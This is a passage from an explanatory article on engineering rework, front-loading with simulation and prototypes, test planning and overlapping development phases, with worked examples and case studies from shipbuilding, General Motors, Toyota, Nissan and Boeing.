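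For physical products, the number of rounds can matter more than the speed of the designers. In Samuel Weiss's estimates, a ten-week electronics round includes two weeks of design and eight weeks of parts, assembly and testing. Three consecutive rounds take 30 weeks. If designers work twice as fast, each round shrinks to nine weeks and the total to 27. If they instead spend the full two weeks and use the extra capacity to catch a problem that would have required another round, the total drops to 20 weeks. But if they send out designs sooner with less checking and need a fourth round as a result, the program takes 36 weeks, six weeks longer than before they sped up.

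## Measuring rework and how late it is discovered

A count of iterations doesn't show how long a mistake went unnoticed. In the bicycle lamp example, the engineer learned that the board didn't fit the housing as soon as the board was ready. If nobody had noticed until a factory tried to assemble the lamp, the four-week redesign would have started months later, and a toolmaker might already have cut a mold for the wrong housing.

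Kenneth Cooper, a management consultant at Pugh-Roberts Associates, made the delay in discovering rework a central part of his project models. He developed the approach in the 1970s to help a shipyard work out why it had lost so much money.

### A shipyard's claim against the US Navy

Ingalls Shipbuilding, a division of Litton Industries, was building amphibious assault ships and destroyers for the US Navy in two multibillion-dollar programs. Both ran late and over budget. Ingalls claimed $500 million from the Navy, arguing that the Navy's delays and design changes had disrupted the work. But the shipyard was new and had problems of its own, such as finding enough workers, so someone had to work out how much of the delay and extra cost each side had caused.

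The modeling began in 1976, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Litton Wins $500M Settlement in Shipbuilding Project Dispute*. Cooper's team recreated the history of the programs in a simulation and asked what would have happened without the Navy's delays and changes. The difference between the recreated history and that scenario was the cost of the disruption.

In June 1978 the Navy settled out of court for $447 million. Cooper (1980), in *Naval Ship Production*, attributes at least $200–300 million of that to the model. The settlement is only modest evidence that the model was accurate, because the Navy may have had other reasons to settle and Cooper was working for the claimant.

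### Four pools of work

Cooper named this structure the "rework cycle" only in 1993. In a magazine article that February, *The rework cycle* (Cooper, 1993), he described a project as work that flows between four pools:

- **Work to be done** is work nobody has completed yet.
- **Work really done** is correct and will never need redoing.
- **Undiscovered rework** contains errors nobody has found, so everyone counts it as done.
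- **Known rework** contains errors somebody has found and now has to correct.

Three quantities control the flow of work. Productivity is the amount of work people complete per hour. Quality is the share of completed work that won't need redoing. Discovery time is the average time an error stays hidden. Corrections can be wrong too, so some work goes through the cycle several times.

Productivity and quality can move in opposite directions. A team that issues 20 drawings a week at 50 percent quality gets 10 right, while a seemingly slower team that issues 15 at 80 percent gets 12 right. Cooper (1994) warns in *The $2,000 hour* that the usual responses to a late project, such as overtime and rapid hiring, can reduce quality and delay the project further.

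While an error stays hidden, other people rely on the faulty work. If a designer puts a bulkhead in the wrong place, colleagues may route pipes and cables around it, and their drawings will be wrong too. Cooper considers undiscovered rework the single most important source of cost and schedule crises. He writes that people usually discover it through later work or testing, sometimes years after the mistake.

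### Reading the three quantities from revision records

A firm that records hours worked can estimate all three quantities from those hours and its release and revision dates. Productivity is the number of items completed in a period divided by the hours worked in it. *The Rework Cycle* (Cooper, March 1993), a follow-up to the earlier paper with the same main title, gives simple methods for estimating the other two.

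To estimate quality, an analyst divides the number of revisions in one round by the number of items in the round before, and subtracts the result from 1. If engineers issue 500 drawings at revision A and later issue 350 at revision B, the quality of the work on revision A was:

1 − 350/500 = 0.30

This assumes that a revision takes as much effort as the previous version. If each took half as much, the 350 revisions would take as much effort as 175 full drawings, and quality would be 0.65. Cooper adjusted his published figures for this difference in effort. The adjustment matters because, as with the lamp drawings, some revisions only correct a spelling mistake.

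To estimate discovery time, the analyst plots the cumulative number of first releases, first revisions, second revisions and so on against the date. The horizontal distance between neighboring curves is roughly the discovery time.

That distance can be too long. Suppose engineers release 50 drawings a month for ten months and revise 70 percent of them exactly four months after release. The 175th release comes at month 3.5 and the 175th revision at month 9, so the curves are 5.5 months apart at that point instead of four. An analyst can avoid this error by matching each revision to the previous release of the same drawing. Even then, the interval includes the time it took to correct the problem and any time the problem waited in a queue after it was found.

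### A hundred tasks at 70 percent quality

Suppose a team has 100 equal design tasks and works at 70 percent quality. It completes 25 tasks a month, and errors surface four months after each pass through the work.

| Pass | Tasks attempted | Tasks still faulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.81 |

The fractions are averages. As with the mold that had a 30 percent chance of failing, each task needs an average of 1/0.7 attempts, so the total work is 100/0.7, or about 143 tasks' worth. The average number of faulty tasks first drops below one after four passes, but if errors are independent, there is still a 56 percent chance that at least one task is wrong.

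The four passes take about 5.7 months of drafting. The three gaps between them add 12 months, which faster drafting doesn't touch.

| Change | Passes | Months drafting | Months between passes | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5.7 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Drafting is twice as fast | 4 | 2.8 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Quality rises from 70 to 85 percent | 3 | 4.7 | 8 | 12.7 |
| Errors surface after two months instead of four | 4 | 5.7 | 6 | 11.7 |
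| Higher quality and earlier discovery | 3 | 4.7 | 4 | 8.7 |

Halving the time it takes to discover faulty work saves six months. Halving the share of work that is faulty saves five months, and doubling the drafting speed saves less than three. Halving the faulty share also has the advantage of reducing the amount of work, from about 143 task-equivalents to 118.

But when quality is very low, raising it can save more time than discovering rework sooner. At 20 percent quality, the same project would need 21 passes and take about 100 months. Halving the discovery time would save 40 months, but raising quality to 40 percent would save about 54. Cooper reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Faster discovery shortened the schedule most when quality was middling. When quality is very low, he advises improving it first, because the corrections are likely to be wrong too.

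The fixed four-month gap is probably too pessimistic for the later passes. A teaching model from MIT OpenCourseWare (2013) keeps discovery time constant for the first half of a project, then cuts it to 45 percent of its original length when the project is 80 percent complete and to 10 percent at the end. If "complete" means tasks done correctly, the three gaps in the example shrink from a combined 12 months to about 4.5. Doubling the drafting speed would then save 28 percent of the total time instead of 16 percent. The teaching model's percentages are assumptions, though, not measurements.

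The estimate of 143 task-equivalents may be too optimistic, because it assumes that one error never causes another. In *Project Dynamics*, an MIT course lecture, Lyneis (2012) simulates a project with 1,000 tasks at a normal quality of 85 percent. At one task per person-month, the simple formula gives 1,176 person-months, but the simulated project needs 1,570. The course's model lets undiscovered errors cause new ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

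Faster thinking could also shorten discovery time if colleagues find errors by using each other's drawings. But it can't reveal a fault that shows up only in a physical part. In another of the course's models, Lyneis assumes that design work can uncover at most 60 percent of design errors and the rest surface only during building and testing. On that assumption, at least 12 of the 30 faulty tasks from the first pass would stay hidden until then.

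### Benchmarks from a consultancy's own cases

Cooper also reported how much rework his firm had found in dozens of development projects. A "full rework cycle" is the effort of doing all the work again. The last column converts his ranges with the formula from the example, quality = 1/(1 + rework cycles), and uses his overall maximum of 0.90 for the top of the software range.

| Type of project | Full rework cycles | Quality |
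|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | From very little to 1.5 | 0.90 to 0.40 |
| Large construction, such as power plants and warships | About 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.67 to 0.29 |
| Electronic systems with new hardware and software | 1 to 9 | 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Advanced military aerospace | Typically 4 or more | 0.20 or less |

The ranges are wide, even within one type of project. An electronic system at the bottom of its range would need five times as much design work as one at the top. Larger technological leaps went with lower quality, which partly explains the poor aerospace figures. Many of the commercial software projects, by contrast, adapted something that already existed.

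Errors typically went undiscovered for a quarter to three-quarters of the planned length of the design work, or three to nine months for a design effort planned to take a year. Three gaps of that length would add 9 to 27 months.

These figures come from the firm's clients, and Cooper acknowledges that managers rarely hire consultants for projects that are going smoothly, so the true ranges probably extend to higher quality. The construction projects each cost well over $1 billion. Cooper doesn't say how many projects of each type he included, so a planner can't tell how much to rely on each range.

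Cooper and Mullen compared commercial and defense software projects in 1993. Lyneis reports that the comparison covered 21 projects at six companies, 14 of them commercial and seven for defense. Neimeier (1994), in *Dynamic Software Life Cycle Model*, gives the average quality as 68 percent for the commercial projects and 34 percent for the defense projects. At 68 percent, completing 100 tasks would take the work of about 147 tasks, and at 34 percent it would take the work of about 294. Seven defense projects are too few for a precise average, and none of the projects measured hardware work, but the comparison still suggests that two teams doing the same kind of work can have very different amounts of rework.

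### How a project can stay 70 percent complete for a year

Undiscovered rework also distorts progress reports. In the example, all 100 tasks look finished after the first pass, although 30 are wrong. The whole job takes the equivalent of about 143 tasks, including rework, so the team is only 70 percent done.

Cooper describes a client with about 1,000 people developing a large new system. The project seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. After another year, in which it used another thousand staff-years, it seemed to have made no progress, and the client called that year the "lost year".

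Cooper estimates that the project went from only about 30 percent complete to about 60 percent complete during that year. People had found and corrected much faulty work that earlier reports had counted as finished. Cooper also describes managers who honestly report 90 percent completion when the real figure is 75 or 80.

Once a project ends and its total hours are known, a firm can check its own progress reports. For each reporting date, it divides the hours worked so far by the total, then compares the result with the percentage reported at the time.

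### Reworked parts in General Motors trucks

The best data on rework in vehicle programs come from Bromberg's MIT thesis about General Motors' truck group, *Modeling Design Rework In A Product Development Process* (2000). He defined rework as any change to a part or configuration after its release date, including adjustments that affect a supplier or the assembly process. He used about six years of GM's engineering work orders, the company's name for engineering change orders, and counted the parts listed on each one.

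Bromberg found that four factors explained most of the rework: the number and timing of vehicle programs, the number of parts in each vehicle, the age of its platform (the basic architecture it shares with other models), and how close it was to launch.

In the first development year of four new platforms, the group reworked each part at least once on average. Vehicles with more parts also had more rework per part. For a truck with 4,500 parts, the group could expect about 6,500 reworks, or 1.4 per part, counting repeated changes to the same part.

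On six platforms, rework fell by about 15 percent with each additional year of development, and by 10 to 20 percent in individual programs. Engineers may have learned from experience, but they also reused more parts as a platform aged. Reused parts are less likely to need rework, so the 15 percent doesn't measure learning alone.

The timing was similar across more than 30 completed programs. Nearly 30 percent of the rework came in the year after launch, so a lead time that ends at launch doesn't count that rework. The launch quarter accounted for about 12 percent.

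Bromberg combined the factors to forecast rework. For a minor update in the platform's second year, the 4,500-part truck's total falls by 15 percent to 5,525 reworked parts, 663 of them in the launch quarter. A major redesign would multiply that total by 1.4, giving 7,735. The group's forecast is the sum for all the vehicles it is developing.

The forecasts followed the low points of the actual data but missed three peaks. Managers attributed the 1992–93 peak to new emission rules and the 1998–99 peak to the first all-new truck platform in more than ten years. They didn't agree on a reason for the third. Platform age was one of the model's inputs, though, so the new platform should already have raised the 1998–99 forecast. Bromberg tested the model mostly against the records he had used to build it, so its accuracy for later programs is uncertain.

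The thesis doesn't measure how long errors stayed hidden, but it reports that the group resolved a change within its 90-day target on average. Some changes delayed a vehicle by far more than that, including a late decision to offer a different engine, which set one truck back by 12 months.

Bromberg counted reworked parts instead of work orders because engineers kept orders open and added unrelated changes to them. They did this because managers judged them by the number of orders they issued. The number of orders stayed fairly constant while the number of reworked parts varied a lot. On the order forms, engineers chose "product improvement" as the reason for a change 80 percent of the time, so the records can't show how much of the rework came from mistakes.

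### Why reported shares of rework vary so widely

Recent figures for hardware are scarce. Souza de Melo (2020), in *Engineering design rework in product development projects*, writes that rework can take 30 to 50 percent of engineering capacity. This is a general estimate, not a measurement from the multibillion-dollar aircraft program the thesis studies. The thesis provides better evidence of how rework starts, because it draws on 42 interviews and about 100 company documents.

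The aircraft maker had relied heavily on information from an earlier version of the product and underestimated how complex the new one would be. Under pressure to reach the market, managers overlapped phases and let teams continue with their best guesses. Some of those guesses were wrong, so teams had to redo the work that relied on them, which left less time to work together on the remaining problems.

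The Construction Industry Institute reported a much lower figure. According to Quality Magazine, it found that rework cost an average of more than 12 percent on industrial projects, and that design accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. The research is decades old and covered construction projects, not product development.

Both estimates can be right because they are shares of different totals. The 100-task project from earlier shows how much the choice of total changes the percentage. In the last row, engineering is assumed to make up 10 percent of the project's total cost.

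| What the analyst reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Rework compared with the original work | 43 percent |
| Rework as a share of all engineering work | 30 percent |
| Time spent redoing tasks, as a share of the calendar | Under 10 percent |
| Everything after the first pass, as a share of the calendar | 77 percent |
| Engineering rework as a share of total project cost | 3 percent |

The last figure would be higher if the errors also ruined molds or finished parts. The numbers are all correct, but someone who read the 77 percent as a share of engineering hours would greatly overestimate how much better drafting would help.

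Researchers also disagree about what counts as rework. At General Motors, a new engine option counted as rework even if the original design had no errors. Osborne's figure of 30 percent for unanticipated iteration at Intel likewise included changes in product strategy. A study that counted only engineers' mistakes would give a lower figure for the same projects.

The amount of rework a firm records also depends on when it releases its drawings. Bromberg saw engineers release placeholder parts to meet a deadline. When they later replaced a placeholder with the real design, the change was recorded as rework, although they were designing the part for the first time. A firm that released its drawings later would report less rework for the same work, and might not finish any sooner.

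## Finding problems earlier with simulation and prototypes

Errors take longer to fix the later they are found, so firms try to find them sooner. In *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, Thomke and Fujimoto (2000) call this front-loading, which means moving the discovery and solving of problems to earlier phases of a program. They discuss two main ways to do it.

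The first is to carry knowledge over from earlier projects. Thomke and Fujimoto recommend postmortems, in which a team records what it learned from a finished project. If a clip rattled in the last three dashboards, the next designer can replace it without testing anything. Fujimoto and Takeishi (2001), in *Automobiles*, warn that this is harder than it sounds, partly because people have trouble communicating what they learned.

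The second way is to solve problems faster by combining simulations, which give quick answers, with late prototypes, which are closer to the real product. Thomke (1998) argued that firms can save time and money by switching from simulation to prototypes at the best moment. Early in a project, simulation may find many errors in a week. Later, it can't detect most of the remaining errors, so a prototype will find more.

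### Moving the curve

A plot of the share of problems solved against time can illustrate front-loading. Suppose a program takes 20 months, has 100 problems to solve and builds its first prototype in month 10.

| Month | Problems solved without front-loading | Problems solved with front-loading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 |
| 10 | 30 | 80 |
| 15 | 70 | 95 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 |

The 80 problems in month 10 match a goal that Fujimoto and Takeishi describe at Japanese carmakers, to solve about 80 percent of problems before building the first prototype car. Thomke and Fujimoto's field study at Toyota found that a systematic effort moved problem-solving to earlier stages.

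However, both columns reach 100 in month 20. Front-loading shortens the program only if the team can use its head start, for example by skipping a round of prototypes or ordering tools sooner. If one of the last five problems takes until month 20 to solve, solving 50 others earlier saves effort but doesn't bring the launch forward.

### How much of the ten months came from front-loading?

In the best-known case, some Japanese carmakers cut engineering lead time from about 30 months to about 20 or less in the mid-1990s. Fujimoto and Takeishi, who count these months from the point when the design is fixed, call front-loading the leading contributor to the cut. They describe it as a combination of three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD), simulation, early design reviews and lessons from previous projects.

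The evidence doesn't show how many of the ten months it saved. In a revised version of his 1997 paper on the case, Fujimoto wrote that systematic data collection on these cuts hadn't started, and he offered preliminary anecdotal evidence. His paper *Japanese Automobile Product Development in the 1990s* attributes the cuts to front-loading, overlapping phases and dividing up tasks. Carmakers were also simplifying their designs and sharing platforms between models in the 1990s, which probably left engineers with less to design.

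The way development time is measured may also exaggerate the effect. If a team runs three months of crash simulations before the design is fixed instead of afterwards, its engineering lead time falls by three months even if the car goes on sale on the same day.

Katoh, in *The Collaborative Digital Process Methodology achieved the half lead-time*, reports that Nissan took two and a half years to develop a car in the 1980s, and a year and a half, with three rounds of prototypes, in the 1990s. The Note, launched in January 2005, took 10.5 months and one round. If dropping two rounds explained the whole saving since the 1990s, each round would have taken nearly four months.

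But Nissan must also have changed how it made tools. In the 1980s, Japanese toolmakers needed 13 to 16 months to make a car's body dies, longer than the whole Note program. They must have become faster since then or started before the program's official start. Katoh describes how carmakers began to turn measurements of a clay model directly into instructions for the machines that cut the dies. That speeds up toolmaking even if no one finds problems earlier.

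Katoh helped develop these methods, so his account isn't neutral. The 10.5 months may also leave out the concept and styling work. Siemens' *Continuous improvement*, a page promoting software that Nissan used, says Nissan previously needed 20 months from freezing the styling to starting production, and the 10.5 months may start at the same point.

Front-loading probably explains a good part of the time saved in both cases, because a firm that drops a round of prototypes has to find the problems some other way. But a planner shouldn't expect it to save ten months by itself.

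### How many tests to run

Earlier testing isn't free. Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, derived a rule for simple cases:

number of tests = √(avoidable cost / cost of one test)

The avoidable cost, A, is the cost of redesign that testing could prevent. The square root follows if n tests are spread evenly over a program and the cost of redesign is proportional to the time an error can stay hidden. Doubling the number of tests then halves both that time and the cost of redesign. If c is the cost of one test, the total cost of redesign and testing is A/n + cn, which is lowest when n = √(A/c).

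Suppose a company is developing a cordless drill, and redesign could cost $800,000. Testing a prototype costs $50,000, including $20,000 for the sample and $30,000 for a three-week delay. The rule gives √($800,000/$50,000), or four tests. They cost $200,000 and leave $200,000 of redesign, for a total of $400,000. If a $5,000 simulation could find the same problems, the company would run about 13 of them, and the total would fall by 68 percent, to about $127,000.

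If simulation can find only half of the problems, measured by what they cost to fix, applying the rule to each half gives nine simulations and three prototype tests, for a total of about $373,000. The saving shrinks to 7 percent, or slightly more if the prototypes also catch some of the problems that simulation could find. Even free simulations would save only 29 percent, because the other half of the problems would still cost $283,000.

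Thomke and Bell also found that a firm should pay for a few accurate tests when each test is a more refined version of the last, but may do better with many cheap, less accurate tests when they find different problems.

### Eight gears, together or one at a time

A firm also has to decide whether to test design alternatives at the same time or in sequence. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models this choice. Testing them all at once gives the answer soonest, but the firm pays for some tests that earlier results would have made unnecessary.

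Suppose the drill's gearbox is too noisy, and engineers have eight possible gear designs, exactly one of which will solve the problem. Each design is equally likely to be the right one, and testing it shows whether it is. Delay costs $10,000 a week, or $2,000 per working day. The table gives the average total cost, including delay, for three kinds of test.

| Designs per round | Average tests | Average rounds | Machined samples ($20,000 each, 3 weeks) | Cheap samples ($2,000 each, 3 weeks) | Simulations ($3,000 each, 1 day) |
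|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 8 | 1 | $190,000 | $46,000 | $26,000 |
| Four | 6 | 1.5 | $165,000 | $57,000 | $21,000 |
| Two | 5 | 2.5 | $175,000 | $85,000 | $20,000 |
| One | 4.5 | 4.5 | $225,000 | $144,000 | $22,500 |

With machined samples, the cheapest of these plans is to test four designs at a time. If samples become cheap but still take as long to make, the company should test all eight at once. With simulations that take one day, it should test two at a time, because waiting a day for a result costs little.

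Loch and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that cheaper tests favor testing in parallel and faster tests favor testing in sequence. Drug companies, for example, went from testing five to ten compounds at a time to testing hundreds or thousands once each test became cheap. In the model, the first batch is also the most likely to contain the answer. With machined samples, testing four gears, then three, then one would save nearly $4,000 more than testing two batches of four.

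The advice is less clear when tests can give wrong answers. According to the abstract of the published paper, such errors make parallel testing less attractive, but Loch and colleagues said the opposite in their 1999 draft. The effect may depend on details of the model, so neither version is a safe general rule.

In practice, the company would probably machine at least one sample of the winning gear before ordering tools. Simulating two designs at a time takes 2.5 days on average and the sample takes three weeks, for a total of 3.5 weeks, compared with 4.5 weeks for testing machined samples four at a time. Simulating first therefore shortens the whole job by only 22 percent, even though each simulation is 15 times as fast as a physical test.

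This saving depends on the simulation being right. Suppose a quarter of the gears chosen with it are too noisy once machined, and each replacement has the same chance of success. The engineers then need an average of 1.33 rounds of samples, which take four weeks. Adding the 2.5 days of simulation brings the total back to 4.5 weeks. The company still spends about half as much, but it doesn't finish any sooner.

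### Aircraft and engines designed on computers

CAD and simulation made analysis much easier from the 1980s onward, so their history shows how easier analysis can affect a schedule. One of their clearest successes was finding interference, where two parts would occupy the same space. People used to discover many of these clashes when they built a full-size mock-up or the first real product.

In the early 1990s, Boeing designed the 777 entirely as 3D computer models. *The BOEING 777*, a paper on how the company checked the design, reports that engineers could view up to 1,500 part models together on screen, and that the aircraft had far fewer assembly problems than earlier ones. A case study, *Boeing 777: Use of Modeling and Simulation in Systems Design*, reports that, compared with the 757 and 767, engineering change requests fell from 6,000 to 600, the time to process each one halved, and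 material rework fell by 90 percent. These differences also reflect everything else Boeing changed between the programs.

Machine Design's *Boeing plans virtual everything before 7E7 rollout* quotes Boeing director Kevin Fowler as recalling that about 20 percent of the hydraulic tubes in the first fuselage still had some interference. The article also reports a forecast that simulation would make the 7E7's development 18 months shorter than the 777's.

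The 787, originally called the 7E7, took about seven years to develop. The 777 had taken less than five, from its launch in October 1990 to its first airline service in June 1995. AIN (2026) attributes confusion over the 787's configuration to suppliers. A simulation can check whether the specified parts fit together, but not whether a supplier will deliver them as specified.

Chrysler also reported large time savings in the late 1990s. According to The Auto Channel's *Chrysler Models Engine Parts in Half the Time* (1998), the company created the computer model of a new cylinder head in four months, five months faster than any before it, and cut prototype tooling from 16 weeks to eight. In WardsAuto's *Chrysler Brings New V-6 to Daimler Marriage*, the engineer in charge of a different engine estimated that computers had saved 26 weeks. Both accounts rely on Chrysler's own figures. The five-month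 saving was also for a single part, so the whole engine would be ready five months sooner only if everyone else had been waiting for that part.

In 1996, Toyota began using digital engineering to find assembly problems. Negishi and Ishihara report in *Innovative Vehicle Development Process Using Digital Engineering* (2001) that it reduced development time and cost. According to The Detroit News, Toyota used 60 prototypes for the 2002 Camry, fewer than 20 for the Solara coupe and none for the 2005 Avalon.

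Toyota's Avalon took 18 months from final styling to production, its team's shortest time. But Nissan reported 10.5 months for the Note with a round of prototypes. Either the companies measured from different points, or something other than prototypes determined how long Toyota took.

### Better tools and a wider gap

Individual success stories don't show whether better tools generally make programs faster. To find out, Thomke and Fujimoto combined new data with the earlier car studies, for a total of 72 projects between 1980 and 1999. The new round of data collection included about 400 questions on each project. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Thomke reports that American and European firms had narrowed the gap with Japan by the early 1990s, but that it widened again later in the decade.

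Yet the Western firms had better tools. They used more three-dimensional CAD and ran more detailed crash simulations. They also built at least as many physical prototypes as their Japanese competitors, and across the study the number of prototypes per project did not fall significantly overall.

Thomke attributes much of this to how firms used the tools. Some Japanese firms ran their first crash simulations within months of starting the vehicle's layout, months earlier than other firms. The early models were probably crude, but they made departments discuss problems while changes were still cheap. Japanese engineers also did more of the computer work themselves. Western firms relied more on specialists, which added a handoff and could create a queue like the one at the simulation desk in the climate-control model.

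Engineers also didn't always believe simulation results. When managers paid for more simulation, expecting to save on prototypes, some teams built extra prototypes to check the simulations' accuracy. Thomke considers some of this skepticism justified because some virtual tests were poor substitutes for physical ones, but he thinks it wasted a lot of money in areas such as crash testing.

BMW, by contrast, had to change how its groups worked together to benefit from simulation. Nissan had to include its suppliers, which handled about 70 percent of a car's components. According to Katoh, Nissan gave them inexpensive software for viewing and measuring three-dimensional designs so they could work without paper drawings. Ku and Fujimoto (2000) found that three-dimensional CAD could shorten suppliers' lead times, but suppliers lacked training programs for it.

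The comparison between regions doesn't prove that organization caused the gap. Thomke mentions other possible causes, including complacency at Western firms that were earning record profits. The stricter rules that increased the need for prototypes may also have hidden some of what simulation saved. Still, the firms with the best tools didn't gain on the others, as they should have if better analysis were enough to shorten a program.

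### When a simulation takes a second

Engineers can now replace some simulations with a learned physics model, a neural network trained on the results of earlier simulations or measurements. Conventional software may simulate the air flowing around a car by dividing the space into millions of cells and calculating how the air in each affects its neighbors, which can take hours or days. A trained network can predict the result for a new shape in seconds. The prediction may be poor if the shape is very different from those in the training data.

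A faster simulation run saves little time if the run was only a small part of the job. In the gear example, cutting each simulation from a day to a second would save 2.5 days out of 17.5, or 14 percent, because the machined sample would still take three weeks. A faster run also wouldn't shorten the time it takes to prepare the simulation.

Training a network also takes time. If it needs 500 simulated examples, each simulation takes a day and the company can run ten at once, producing the examples takes 50 days. That makes it a bad way to choose between eight gears, which the company could simulate directly in one day. It makes more sense for a company that designs similar gearboxes every year and can train the network before the next program starts.

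The larger benefit may come from trying more designs. Suppose the engineers use the learned model to compare hundreds of gears instead of eight, and this raises a machined sample's chance of working from 75 to 95 percent. The average time spent on samples would fall from four weeks to about 3.2, saving about four days, compared with the 2.5 days saved by the faster runs.

But this works only if the model is accurate about whatever makes the samples fail. If the original simulations didn't account for gear wear, a network trained on them won't either, however many designs it compares.

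### Problems that weren't in the model

Toyota had this kind of trouble after it began relying more on simulation and building fewer prototypes. Brian Lyons, a manager at the company, described the results in Gordon's *Digital Prototypes?*. The engine of the 2001–2003 Prius worked well for hundreds of thousands of simulated miles. But over several years of real driving, certain fuels used in the United States left carbon deposits on the throttle body, and a warning light kept coming on. Toyota had to extend the warranty.

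A few more prototypes might not have revealed this either. The deposits took years to cause trouble, so engineers would have needed to run the engines on the right fuels for long enough, or find a way to speed up the buildup.

Toyota kept using simulation but increased its physical testing, and asked staff from sales and other departments to drive the cars in realistic conditions. Lyons said that the Highlander, developed this way, was the most problem-free car the company had launched up to then. This is one manager's account, and the Highlander may also have had fewer problems for other reasons.

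Even when a simulation includes the right physics, its error can leave engineers unsure whether a design meets a limit. Katoh reports that crash models grew from about 10,000 elements in the 1980s to more than a million, and could predict the deformation in a crash test to within 10 percent. Suppose part of a car may bend inward by at most 100 millimeters. If the simulation predicts 80, the real figure should stay below about 90, and engineers can be fairly confident that the design meets the limit. If it predicts 95, the real figure could be about 105, so they need a physical test or a stronger design. A firm can avoid some tests by leaving a larger safety margin, but the product may become heavier or more expensive.

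Nissan moved 45 percent of its thousands of evaluation items to simulation, leaving more than half for physical testing. In its technical review, Nissan (2023) describes a digital phase followed by a phase with physical prototypes. The digital phase is meant to reduce the chance that a prototype misses its targets and engineers have to redesign it.

Some tests remain because the law requires them. US airworthiness rules allow the maker of a large airliner to rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method is reliable. They also require a test in which a jet engine loses a compressor or fan blade while running at its maximum permitted speed.

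Simulation can still improve the chance of passing tests like these the first time, much as an early prototype did for the mold in Ulrich and Eppinger's example. If building and testing an engine takes ten weeks, raising that chance from 70 to 95 percent cuts the average time to pass from 14.3 weeks to 10.5. Further simulation could save at most another half a week, because the engineers would still have to build and test one engine.

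## Running phases in parallel

Front-loading helps a firm find problems earlier. A firm can also start a phase before the phase it depends on has finished. This overlap is the core of concurrent engineering, which had become the usual way to develop products by about 2000.

In the 1960s, Boeing took the 727-100 through three formal engineering phases, one after another, according to Ford and Sterman's *Overcoming the 90% Syndrome* (1999). For the later 777, it overlapped nine phases, with eleven loops between them, and began major assembly before engineers had completed 90 percent of the product definition.

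When phases overlap, people in the later phase have to work from preliminary information. If that information changes, they may have to redo their work.

### When an early start pays

*A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney, 1997) presents a method for deciding which tasks to overlap and applies it to electronic pagers and car doors. *Improving overlapping between testing and design in engineering product development processes* (Tahera, Earl and Eckert, 2013) explains the two tests the method uses.

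Whether two tasks are good candidates for overlap depends on how quickly the information from the earlier task settles and how much work a late change would cause in the later one. A preliminary figure is often a range, such as a motor width of 60 to 90 millimeters, which narrows as the designers learn more. Overlap is most promising when the information settles quickly and the later task can easily absorb changes.

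Suppose a company is developing a desk fan. Its designers need 10 weeks to design the housing, and a toolmaker then needs 12 weeks to make the mold, so the mold is ready after 22 weeks. If the toolmaker starts from a preliminary shape after week 5, and the shape doesn't change, the mold is ready after 17 weeks. If the shape does change, the toolmaker finds out at the end of week 10 and has to correct the mold before continuing. The table gives the average number of weeks until the mold is ready.

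| Chance that the shape changes | Correction takes 1 week | Correction takes 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 17.2 | 19 |
| 80 percent | 17.8 | 25 |

Starting early is worse than waiting only when a change is likely and slow to correct. It gains five weeks, so it saves time on average if the chance of a change, multiplied by the length of the correction, is less than five weeks. If the correction takes ten weeks, the chance of a change has to be below 50 percent.

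A correction can take ten weeks even if the toolmaker has done only five weeks' work, for example when the steel is ruined and a new block takes weeks to arrive. If the toolmaker could always discard the work and restart at once, an early start would never delay the mold, because at worst the work would restart after week 10, when it would have started anyway. The company would still have to pay for the five wasted weeks, so overlap can increase effort without increasing lead time.

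The British diesel engine maker that Tahera and colleagues studied begins its next design before it has finished testing the current one. One of its endurance tests repeatedly heats and cools an engine to see whether the cylinder head cracks. The test runs for 1,000 hours, which takes about two months on the test bed. Buying the parts takes another three months, and building the prototype and processing the results takes one more. A crack may not appear until late in the test, after the company has ordered parts for the next design.

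The company overlaps these tasks anyway because it has a fixed date for bringing the engine to market. Running a test like this in each of its three testing phases would take 18 months if the company waited for the results each time before ordering the next parts, and about 14 months if it ordered them as soon as each test began.

### What late changes cost a carmaker

*Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering* (Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer, 2002) follows ten design decisions about the climate-control system at a German maker of high-end cars. Terwiesch spent four months at the company, and the study included about 100 interviews.

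For three parts of the air intake, the researchers traced 18 changes made after engineers had released their first precise information. Late changes cost far more than early ones. One made after work on the production tools had started cost €190,000. The project manager's rule of thumb was that the same change cost ten times as much in each successive phase. By that rule, a change that would cost €2,000 before work on the prototype tools started would cost €20,000 once it had started and €200,000 once work on the production tools had started. The 18 changes weren't identical, so they support a steep rise but not the exact factor of ten.

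The developers of the control software, by contrast, kept settings such as fan speeds in a separate memory module, so they could change them cheaply even after a customer had bought the car. Test results for these settings could therefore arrive late without doing much harm.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found that engineers could choose what kind of preliminary information to pass on. They compare this to ordering a taxi the day before a flight. The traveler can give an exact arrival time, which will probably be wrong, or a six-hour range, which will probably be right but too wide for the driver to plan around. In product development, an exact figure causes rework if it later changes, and a range that is too wide can leave the next team with nothing to do, which the researchers call starvation.

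The range the next team can tolerate depends on its task. The climate-control engineers could lay out pipes with only a rough idea of how much warm water the engine would supply, but they needed the figure to within about 5 percent to size the extra heater.

Sometimes a team can prepare for every outcome. While managers were still deciding whether the car would have a device for storing engine heat, the engineers designed the engine compartment both with and without it. This kept them working, but it used more engineering time and prototype hardware. The method wouldn't have worked for the software settings, which had millions of possible combinations.

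A firm can also make late changes cheaper. The carmaker could cut its prototype dies from softer steel, which was easier to rework. But such measures usually have drawbacks, such as a more expensive part or a product that performs less well.

### Overlap in 140 electronics projects

Terwiesch and Loch (1999), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, tested statistically whether overlap shortens projects, using 140 completed projects from several electronics industries around the world. Overlap was associated with shorter projects, and the reduction was larger when teams resolved uncertainty early. This fits the first of Krishnan and colleagues' tests, which is how quickly information settles.

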